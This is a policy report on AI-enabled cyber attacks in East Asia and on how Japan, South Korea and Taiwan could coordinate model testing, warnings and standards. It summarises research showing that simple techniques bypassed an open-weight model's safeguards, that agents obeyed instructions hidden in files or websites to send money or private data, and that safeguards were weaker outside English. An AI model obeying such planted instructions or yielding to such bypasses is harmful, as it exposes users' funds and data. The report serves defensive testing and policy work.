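A criminal cannot easily get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove whatever safeguards it has. Japan's AI Safety Institute has therefore tested how well such models write exploits. On 2 October 2026 it reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. A second test, published four weeks later, had a very different result. It found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

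The institute used a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model wrote exploits and submitted them to a grading tool, which ran the code and scored how much control each exploit achieved. A score of 16 means the exploit can make V8 run any code the attacker chooses. Each model had one attempt at each vulnerability, with a limit of 300 exchanges.

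| Model | Developer | Weights | Average score out of 16 | Vulnerabilities where it reached the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, United States | Closed | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Open | 3.37 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 had scored only 0.61 at first. The testers checked the records and found that it had never submitted anything to the grading tool for 32 of the 41 vulnerabilities. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. They reran only the two Z.ai models with the new settings, so their scores are not quite comparable with Claude's. The American institute, CAISI, had published a score of about 9.8 for the same model, but it took the best of three attempts. Testers need to see each other's scores and settings to catch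 problems like the one behind the 0.61.

The institute tested V8 on its own, without a real browser's other protections, and the models may have seen solutions to these published flaws during training. A second test, by the security firm Irregular, was closer to a real attack. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

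Safeguards on an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations at the time.

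Another open-weight model has since reached a higher level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, whose developer published its weights in November, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges, although neither completed the institute's hardest range. The US government had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and one other model in June, but within about five months anyone could download a comparable model.

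### The attacks of autumn 2026

Japanese companies reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They reported 303 in all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold. From April to June, they reported fewer than 200 cases a month. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which collects the reports, received 2,094 between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

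The surge was real, but the figures are a poor measure of AI's part in it. They cover all unauthorised access, and the belief that AI helped in many cases is based on how the attackers behaved. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) points out that one break-in at a cloud provider can lead several of its customers to file reports. Companies report a breach within days of discovering it, so some of October's cases may have begun earlier. But the data exclude banks and telecommunications companies, so the full total is higher.

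South Korea suffered a similar wave in the same weeks, and attackers exposed millions of personal records across Japan and South Korea (Sim and Teo, 2026, *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*). *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) found that AI helped the attackers operate at scale, but old systems and weak security let them in. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against critical infrastructure in 2025, though most were probably automated probes that failed.

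*Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Japan's ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" and that the government promised a package of emergency measures at the end of October. Better passwords and faster patching would have stopped many of these attacks. An international body cannot do that work for companies, so it would be a mistake to judge it by the number of breaches.

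### How incident-response teams work together

Each of the three democracies has a national incident-response team, which helps victims and coordinates repairs. Suppose a company in Osaka finds that someone has copied its customer records to a server in Busan.

1. The company tells JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination team.
2. JPCERT/CC contacts KrCERT/CC, its counterpart in the Korea Internet & Security Agency.
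3. KrCERT/CC asks the company that hosts the server to preserve the evidence and shut the server down.
4. Both teams circulate traces of the attack, such as network addresses and malicious files, so that other organisations can search for them.

The Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT) has made such contact easier since 2003. Its members are response teams from the region's "economies", a term that allows Taiwan's teams, TWCERT/CC and TWNCERT, to belong alongside China's. They keep a list of emergency contacts, meet every year and hold an annual drill. By the five tests, APCERT comes closer to being a standing body than anything Japan and South Korea have set up for AI, although its secretariat staff work for a member, JPCERT/CC.

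APCERT's members share information voluntarily and act when there is an attack or a flaw to report. If a laboratory in London found that a new model could take over a well-defended network, they would have no malicious file to circulate or server to shut down. APCERT is also as unsuitable as the Seoul secretariat for sharing unpatched weaknesses, because China's national team is a member.

### Work on North Korea and on finance

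The United States, Japan and South Korea have had a diplomatic working group on North Korean cyber operations since December 2023. In January 2025 they jointly blamed North Korea for several cryptocurrency thefts, including the theft of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, and warned the industry about the hackers' methods. Governments that agree on who carried out an attack can coordinate sanctions and make denial harder. But the group deals only with North Korea, so it would not cover an attack on a Japanese company by an unknown criminal using an open-weight model.

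The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team investigates violations of UN sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, set it up in October 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had done this work. In an October 2025 report, it estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024. The team shows that governments can pool sensitive evidence and publish an agreed account without the UN Security Council. But it reports months after events, which is too slow for a warning about a new AI model.

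The G7 is preparing for an AI-related attack on banks. Finance Minister Katayama announced on 16 October 2026 that it would hold tabletop exercises on AI risk, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined crisis. The G7's Cyber Expert Group had already simulated a large cyber attack across its members on 18 May, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials have not set a date for the new exercises. Banks in Seoul and Taipei use much of the same software and the same cloud providers as banks in Tokyo, but they are not guaranteed a part in the exercises.

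### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten countries signed an agreement on AI supply-chain security in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, as part of Pax Silica. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Taiwan was not among them. The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to protect both. They worried that hostile actors might acquire key technology and gain a military or intelligence advantage, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

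The definitions are broad. Sensitive technology includes software, materials, technical knowledge and the means of production, and critical infrastructure ranges from ports and energy systems to digital platforms, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), an AI-generated news item. The news item also lists five working groups, on innovation policy, AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, a supply-chain security centre, and technology security and resilience.

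The group on security and resilience could take up cyber defence, and the term "software" might cover the theft of a closed model's weights. But none of these accounts mentions testing models, warning members about them or sharing the flaws found. The declaration would help a power company under attack by an AI agent only if the company counted as part of the AI supply chain.

### National laws

Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025, and the government planned to bring it fully into force by 2027. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report intrusions. Officials may search internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders for technical signs of an attack, but may not read messages or examine purely domestic traffic. The police, and in grave cases the armed forces, may enter and disable a server that attackers are using, normally with prior approval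 from an independent commission.

Many of those servers are abroad. Japanese police could destroy evidence in a Korean investigation if they disabled a server in Busan without telling their South Korean counterparts. The approvals also take time, and the fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours. Japan and its neighbours could agree beforehand whom to notify and how quickly that contact must reply.

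South Korea's National Intelligence Service protects government systems, while the science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency deal with private companies. The country's 2024 cybersecurity strategy favours acting against attackers before they strike. Private companies must report a break-in within 24 hours of learning about it. Taiwan's Cyber Security Management Act requires government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents within an hour. A shared alert system could build on these reporting duties, but the members would first have to agree on what to report and which of their agencies would receive a partner's warning.

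Japan has begun to connect cyber defence with its AI policy. In June 2026 the government released a draft revision of its AI basic plan, six months after the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft highlights AI-enabled cyber attacks, with models such as Mythos in mind, and proposes closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. The revision would give Japanese officials a reason to join a common body. South Korea and Taiwan have each passed a basic law on AI, but these general frameworks do not set up a channel for warnings about cyber ability.

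### Warning before a model's release

With even a week's notice of a dangerous model, a cyber agency can tell operators to install overdue patches, cut unnecessary internet connections and have staff on duty. Developers and a few testing institutes are the first to know about such models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its cyber scale. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

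The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model about a week later, and the institute published its results on 1 December. Officials in Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei who relied on the published results therefore learned of them about two weeks after the release. Britain may have told some allies privately, but no public arrangement entitled them to the results.

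Before a model's release, a standing body could obtain a short confidential notice for its members' cyber agencies, giving the level the model reached in testing, the test conditions, the planned release date and the kinds of system most at risk. The agencies would not need the exploits. Developers let institutes test unreleased models under agreements with particular governments, so those agreements would have to allow the notice to be shared with other members. Some developers would reasonably object that advance notice could leak and move markets, but banks and regulators handle market-sensitive information every day.

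### Access for defenders

The vetted organisations that could use Mythos from April found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, in August. The first organisations therefore had a head start of about four months, and the Japanese and South Korean organisations that Anthropic admitted in early June had about two months.

Anthropic alone chose who got access, and a company cannot easily judge which South Korean water utility or Taiwanese hospital needs it most. A standing body could keep an agreed list of organisations in each member country, ranked by how much harm their failure would cause, and negotiate access for all of them at once. Small operators without their own specialists could work through the national response team. The first group would have to stay fairly small, because each additional user makes it more likely that access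 will leak, and illegal resale is already a problem.

Access would still depend on Washington, as the June withdrawal showed. Open-weight models have an advantage here because defenders can run them on their own computers, and no government can switch them off.

### Flaws that AI finds

People who find a software flaw are supposed to tell the maker privately and allow time for a patch before they publish. In Japan, the Information-technology Promotion Agency accepts reports and JPCERT/CC coordinates with the makers. This works well when reports arrive one by one. But submissions to the main international catalogue of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the Japanese-language database recently registered nearly twice as many flaws in one quarter as in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Sakana AI (2026). AI probably accounts for part of the increase, though nobody has established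 how much. The American agency that analyses the catalogue has stopped routine work on older entries.

The members of a standing body could agree on which flaws to repair first, and should not create another catalogue of them. Japan's institute has proposed testing which known flaws an open-weight model can exploit and adding the results to the usual measures of severity. A security team would then check whether it uses the affected product, whether outsiders can reach that product and whether the patch is installed. The institute has not yet tested whether this method leads to better decisions. If it does, members could divide the work, with South Korea covering the security programs its banks require and Taiwan covering the routers and storage devices its companies sell worldwide.

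The members would also need a rule against misusing reported flaws. Intelligence agencies everywhere, and Japanese officials who are allowed to enter attackers' servers, have a reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret and use it. If companies suspected that the common body passed flaws to these officials or agencies, they would stop reporting to it. The safest rule is for the body to tell the software's maker first, and to give members only what they need to protect their own systems until a patch is ready.

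### Models that nobody can recall

A warning cannot stop an open-weight model from spreading, but governments have some idea of when such models will arrive. In July 2026 the British institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber attack, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model passes a serious test, defenders can estimate how long they have to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same.

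If the gap holds, an open-weight model could match the Zero Energy results between March and June 2027. This estimate is based on a small number of past models, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have the capability immediately. The estimate is still precise enough for a power company to plan around. A standing body could publish a common deadline for operators to make particular repairs, and revise it as new test results came in.

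A standing body would also need to test each new open-weight model soon after its release. British and American testers worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July. The American institute published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Japan's institute followed on 30 October. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 vulnerabilities cost Japan's institute about $679 in model usage, so money is not the obstacle. Skilled testers are scarce, which is a good reason for countries to share them.

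### Dividing the work

Incident-response teams should keep the jobs they already do well. A new body that took reports of break-ins would slow them down, because victims would have to decide whom to call.

| Task | Who does it now | What a standing body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Helping victims and shutting down attackers' servers | National teams, through APCERT | Nothing |
| Getting a flaw repaired | Makers and national teams | A shared order of priority when reports arrive in bulk |
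| Warning of a model's ability before release | Developers and a few institutes | Notice to every member's cyber agency |
| Giving defenders early access | Each developer, subject to US export law | An agreed list of organisations and joint negotiation |
| Testing open-weight models | Institutes, mostly separately | Shared testers, settings and results, and a common date for repairs |
| Rehearsing an emergency | APCERT for response teams, the G7 for finance | Exercises that include South Korea, Taiwan and sectors such as electricity |

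A small permanent staff could do most of this if it included people who understood both models and networks. They would have to be on call at night and at weekends, as response teams are. An early exercise could begin with a mock message, sent late on a Friday, that a newly published open-weight model can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. The organisers would then measure how long the news took to reach the duty engineer at a power company in each member country.

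## Safety standards and model testing: what a standing body would need to do

A warning about a dangerous model is useful only if its recipients trust the test behind it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to agree on how to test models, which results should worry them, and what developers must do in response. Officials tend to use the word "standards" for all three.

### Four meanings of "standard"

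- A technical standard is a published document that sets out common terms, requirements or procedures. Following it is usually voluntary.
- A test method is a way of measuring what a model does. It includes the questions, the settings and the scoring.
- A risk threshold is a line beyond which somebody treats a model as needing more scrutiny or protection.
- A legal duty is something the law obliges a developer to do.

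A country can set a legal threshold for AI models before it has settled on a safety test, and it can test models without requiring developers to act on the results. South Korea has done both. Its AI law uses a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which a developer can check by adding up its computing time, without testing the model. The science ministry is still working out what a safety evaluation should involve. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has tested how safely several models behave as agents, as part of an international exercise, but no law required those tests, and no developer had to change anything because of the results.

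Governments can also enact legal duties before the technical standards they depend on are ready. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the standards and tools for checking compliance were not ready.

### The three national laws

South Korea is the only one of the three democracies with binding duties for developers of the largest models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A model falls into the strictest class only if it passes the computing threshold, is state of the art and could have severe effects. Its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, keep a system for handling safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how it does both. The law also applies to foreign companies whose systems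 affect the Korean market, and the larger of these companies must appoint an agent in the country.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the breach, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. A fine of this size would matter little to a frontier developer, though the developer might care about a public order from the government of a large market.

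Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. It sets national goals and creates a headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no computing threshold and no penalties. Ministries fill in the detail through guidance, which can carry more weight than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires checks before a system goes into use and again after a major model update, but an American developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government can ignore it.

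Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025, and the law took effect the following month. It sets principles for government policy and requires the digital ministry to develop a way to classify AI risks. The resulting framework covers fifteen kinds of risk, including help with biological and chemical weapons, and calls for each sector's authorities to classify the risks. It places no safety duty on the developer of a frontier model.

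| | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Coverage | AI businesses, with extra duties for high-impact uses and the largest models | AI in general | AI in general |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, plus two other conditions | None | None |
| Duties on frontier developers | Assess and reduce risks, handle incidents, report to the ministry | Cooperate with government policy | None specific |
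| Penalties | Fines of up to 30 million won | None | None |
| Still to come | Detailed notices and guidelines, into 2027 | A promised review of the law | Sector rules based on the risk framework |

Haggard and McKinney argue that outsiders should not treat Seoul and Tokyo as a bloc, because the two governments have chosen different kinds of law and have different industries to protect. The point about laws is correct. Waiting for the three to adopt matching laws would take years, so a standing body would have to concentrate on work that needs no common statute, such as testing.

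### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

The three are fairly typical of middle powers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI, up to 30 July 2026. They looked at four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded whom it bound and with what force. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. An outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

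The 101 documents contained 382 provisions. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were binding. Most of the 136 let a company or agency assess itself, and the great majority did not define a failing score. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a body to evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

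Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated, but they also count Article 30 of South Korea's law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. The article's wording probably explains the inconsistency. It directs companies developing high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain certification beforehand, and although the provision is part of a binding law, it is hard to enforce. Their broader conclusion holds either way, because South Korea does not require frontier developers to submit their models for independent testing.

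Japan had 25 provisions, none in binding law, but was one of only five jurisdictions with more than one provision on every subject. South Korea had 16, eight of them binding, and was the only jurisdiction apart from the EU to attach duties to a property of the model itself. Taiwan did not require reporting of serious incidents. The survey is inconsistent on evaluation in Taiwan, listing some coverage in its summary table but none in its text.

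These counts cover what governments have written down, not whether companies comply, and the Japanese expert's remark suggests that they understate the pressure on companies in Japan. They also exclude defence and national security, and rely on AI-assisted translation for Korean documents. But the resulting errors would have to be very large to turn 22% into a majority.

### The joint tests

The International Network of testing institutes has published three joint exercises, and their most useful results concern the difficulty of testing itself.

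In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their scores.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
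| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, including unanswerable questions | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams shared their code and records to find out why the mathematics scores differed. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. Aligning these removed most of the difference. The reading scores differed because the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, and the others are closer to what a user who makes little effort would get, so none of them is wrong. However, if governments had set a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it in Washington but not in London or Singapore.

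The next exercise, in early 2025, examined whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean, with about 700 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in other languages were usually somewhat weaker than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In several languages, including Mandarin, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

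Native speakers also noticed that models answering in Japanese or Korean tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A translated test could miss this, and a scoring program that looks for blunt refusals could misread the answers. This gives other countries a good reason to accept Japan's and South Korea's results for tests in those languages.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Its strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to send money or private data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. These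 figures exaggerate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks.

The scoring was also unreliable. The exercise used other AI models as judges, and their verdicts differed from those of human assessors in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI verdicts were usually more lenient. An automatic test scored this way could pass models that should fail, so people would need to check a sample of its verdicts.

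In a separate strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking puzzles, varying one setting at a time and giving each model ten attempts at every puzzle. Each model solved about half of the 79 puzzles in the easier set in some attempts but not others. An institute that allowed one attempt could therefore rate the same model as much less capable than an institute that allowed ten and counted the best. Making the models' answers more random reduced one model's success and had little effect on the other's. Letting the models process more than about a million tokens (word fragments) barely helped either.

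### Who ran the tests

Taking part in a joint test can mean anything from translating questions to running the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines the role of each of the ten institutes in the network. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, although Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise.

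Japan and South Korea fall in between. Their institutes can run tests, but neither has led one of the network's exercises or chosen its overall design. In the 2025 language exercise, Japan's institute reran the Japanese questions to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. South Korea's ran its own variations in the agent exercise, using models of several sizes. The larger models usually behaved more safely, with one unexplained exception on fraud.

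Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. Members have continued to work together in smaller groups, as the British and Americans did on a Chinese model in 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also turned to writing guidance. Its *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, explains how outside testers should choose an existing automatic test, get the best performance out of a model, and record and debug their work. Following it would have prevented some of the problems of 2024. But the guide leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of uplift and the interpretation of results, the areas that matter most for advanced AI risk. It refers readers elsewhere for some of these and says the network may cover them later.

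### Japan's benchmark project

JAI-Trust, the Japanese benchmark project that the two institutes discussed at their October 2026 workshop, could fill part of this gap. It appears to continue a project that the Japan AI Safety Institute started in October 2025 under the slogan "All Japan/One Team". The institute brought together experts from different organisations to turn general safety advice into tests that developers can run. The experts spent the first months deciding how to design the tests and preparing sample questions for different uses and kinds of content.

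A Japanese benchmark is clearly useful in Japan, and the 2025 language exercise already included 48 questions from a Japanese collection. Such a benchmark would be more useful to other countries if its designers separated the parts that depend on Japanese from those that do not. A Korean tester could probably reuse a test of whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, after careful translation, but would have to rewrite one on Japanese social bias. The designers also have to decide how much to publish. Anyone can check a test whose questions are public, but developers may train on those questions, deliberately or not, which raises scores without making the models safer. The designers could publish samples and keep the rest for the institutes.

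### Agreements with developers

All the named models in the joint exercises were open-weight. For closed or unreleased models, institutes depend on agreements with companies.

South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026. Japan's institute already had one with Anthropic, from October 2025, and one with OpenAI, from May 2026. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the South Korean institute and OpenAI will exchange technical information and develop a way of assessing safety that reflects the Korean language and social context. They still had to settle the details at a later meeting. South Korea's science ministry announced the agreement on 17 June, while the American order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models was still in force. The reported terms do not guarantee the institute access to a model before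 its release, and a memorandum with a company would not override an American export order.

Separate deals have advantages. Japan did not have to wait for South Korea, and each institute could start with the problems of its own language. Working together also builds trust, and a company may show more to one institute it knows than to a committee of ten governments.

Agreements between developers and individual governments can weaken a common position if each government accepts terms that stop it from sharing results with the others. A developer can also offer early access to the government that asks for least, and a government that fears losing that access will hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. The public descriptions of the Japanese and South Korean agreements do not make clear whether either restricts sharing. On balance, the agreements probably help, since neither institute would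 otherwise have much to share. The time to add common clauses is when the parties renew the agreements or negotiate their details. These clauses could cover permission to share results with named partners, the right to publish a summary, the length of notice before a release, and continued access when the developer updates a model.

OpenAI is the best place to start because it already has agreements with both the Japanese and Korean institutes. The institutes could ask OpenAI for permission to run one test together and check each other's results. Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center has no publicly known comparable agreement, and would need either its own or a clause that let the other two share with it.

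### The five-nation pact and ISO

On 11 June 2026, South Korea's standards agency also signed a memorandum in Singapore to work on technical standards with its counterparts from Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada. Jhoo (2026), in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*, describes its purpose as "pre-standardization", which means agreeing on concepts, requirements and test methods before formal drafting begins. The five plan regular workshops, joint technical reports, and trials of standards in fields such as manufacturing and health care. They intend to contribute their drafts to SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission run jointly.

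In SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, experts draft standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. The standards are voluntary, though governments can refer to them in law and buyers can require them in contracts. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Certification shows that a company has procedures for dealing with risk, not that a particular model is safe. The committee is also working on methods for testing AI, including red-teaming, and on ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for checking whether AI systems meet requirements.

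Japan is not a party to the five-nation pact, but it has considerable influence in SC 42. Staff of its AI Safety Institute attend SC 42's general meetings, help run the Japanese committee that prepares its votes, and chair the groups that turn some international standards into Japanese ones. Japan and South Korea could therefore support the same proposals without any new agreement. Taiwan is not a member of ISO, so it can adopt the standards but cannot vote on them.

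ISO is a good place to settle vocabulary, the contents of a test report and the qualifications of testers, because these change slowly. An international standard commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication, and in that time a test of hacking ability can go from impossible to trivial for AI models. The testing institutes would therefore have to maintain the test questions and thresholds on their own and revise them every few months. All five countries in the pact have institutes in the International Network, so they can easily pass on the parts of a method that have stopped changing.

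### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition means one government accepts another's test report without repeating the whole test. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, around thirty countries, including Japan and South Korea, already accept each other's security certificates for IT products up to a certain level of scrutiny. For AI, the main benefit would be speed. If the Japanese institute tested a new open-weight model, South Korean officials could start telling operators the next day what to patch.

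The members would have to earn that trust by comparing their work. At least once a year, each institute could test the same model independently and explain any difference in the scores, as the three institutes did in 2024. Each report would need to give the exact model version, instructions, number of attempts, computing limits and scoring method. It would also need to include the full records for partners allowed to see them, because such records exposed the faulty set-up behind Japan's first GLM-5.3 score.

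Members should accept each other's measurements, but each government should decide for itself how to respond to the risk. South Korea could accept that a model solved eight difficult hacking tasks and still respond differently from Japan, because South Korean banks use different software. Each member could also take charge of testing models in its own language. Taiwan's center, for instance, could test them in Mandarin as Taiwanese people write it.

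### One incident report form

Haggard and McKinney write that the Korean and Japanese laws both address incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues, who coded the individual provisions, found no channel for reporting serious incidents in South Korea's law or its decree. A law can require a company to keep a system for handling incidents without requiring it to report any particular one. In July 2026 the Korean ministry was consulting on a further notice that might close part of the gap. For now, the only Korean reporting arrangement in the survey is voluntary guidance for financial companies to report incidents to their supervisor. In Japan, it found reporting duties only in government purchasing.

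An enforceable duty to report needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for companies that don't report. Only three provisions in the survey had both a deadline and a consequence. A standing body could not impose such a duty, but it could give its members a reporting form to use when they impose one, and accept voluntary reports on that form in the meantime.

The OECD has proposed a common framework with 29 criteria for such reports. That is reasonable for a full account weeks later and too long for the first night. A first notice could ask for:

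- the model, its version, and whether anyone can download it
- what happened, or nearly happened, and whether it is continuing
- which safeguards failed, if the sender knows
- how sure the sender is, and what remains unconfirmed
- who else has received the notice, and who may see it
- a person to call at any hour

The incident reporting form should include near misses. South Korea's financial guidance is ahead of most others on this because it calls for companies to report incidents that may occur as well as those that have occurred.

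A common form would also let somebody compare reports. Every reporting duty in the survey requires one company or agency to report on its own systems, and none creates a body to look for the same fault across several developers. Suppose an AI agent in Osaka and another in Taipei, built on different models, both give away passwords after reading the same kind of web page. Each company might treat its case as a minor bug. An official with both reports would see a weakness that affects the whole industry. Collecting such reports is routine work that suits a permanent staff.

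### Pooled access to models

Members could negotiate with developers together and share test results, testers and computing power. Developers would also benefit, because they could deal with one request and one set of security rules. Each government would keep the right to make its own deal, both as a fallback and because some tests involve secrets it will not share.

The joint exercises suggest that if the best-equipped institute always runs the model while the others translate questions, the others will not learn to test models and will be unable to do so when that institute is busy or its government objects. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. That would be slower at first. As a compromise, the most experienced team could run urgent tests, and the institutes could take turns leading routine ones. Japan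 could lead tests of exploit-writing, which it has already tested, and South Korea could lead tests of how a model's size affects an agent's behaviour.

### Agreed thresholds

Existing computing thresholds differ. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model between the two thresholds is therefore in the strictest class in the EU but not in South Korea. Without changing their laws, members of a standing body could agree that a model deserves a quick test if it exceeds the lower threshold or does unexpectedly well on public benchmarks.

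Thresholds based on what a model can do are harder to write, and the survey found no prohibition that takes effect at a defined level of ability in any of the twenty jurisdictions. To be usable, such a threshold would have to specify the test, the amount of computing, the number of attempts, and whether one success is enough. One success in ten attempts should probably count in a hacking test, because an attacker can try ten times. The average result is more informative when testing whether safeguards usually hold in Korean.

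The body could set its first threshold at a level that only the most capable current models reach, and review it every six months. None of the three national laws clearly gives anyone the power to stop the release of a model that crosses this threshold, although South Korea's ministry can order a company to correct a breach of the law.

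## Who could belong to a standing body

Members of a standing body would tell each other about their weaknesses, so choosing them takes more care than inviting countries to a summit. The founders would want members they could trust with secrets and members able to run tests or act on a warning. They would also want enough members that neither China nor the United States could easily single one out for punishment, and enough reach to cover the companies and networks where harm might occur.

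Each new member adds reach and political cover, but also one more place from which a secret can leak. Without a common secrecy agreement, each pair of members needs its own, so three members need three agreements and eight need 28. Taiwan is the hardest case. It has technical ability and strong reasons to keep secrets from Beijing, but admitting it could harm the other members more than admitting anyone else would.

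### Taiwan's diplomatic position

Japan ended formal relations with Taiwan in 1972 and South Korea did so in 1992, when each recognised the government in Beijing. Both still deal with Taipei daily through formally private or semi-official offices, which issue visas, help companies and carry messages between ministries. Officials can therefore talk, but ministers seldom meet, and any agreement is normally between the offices.

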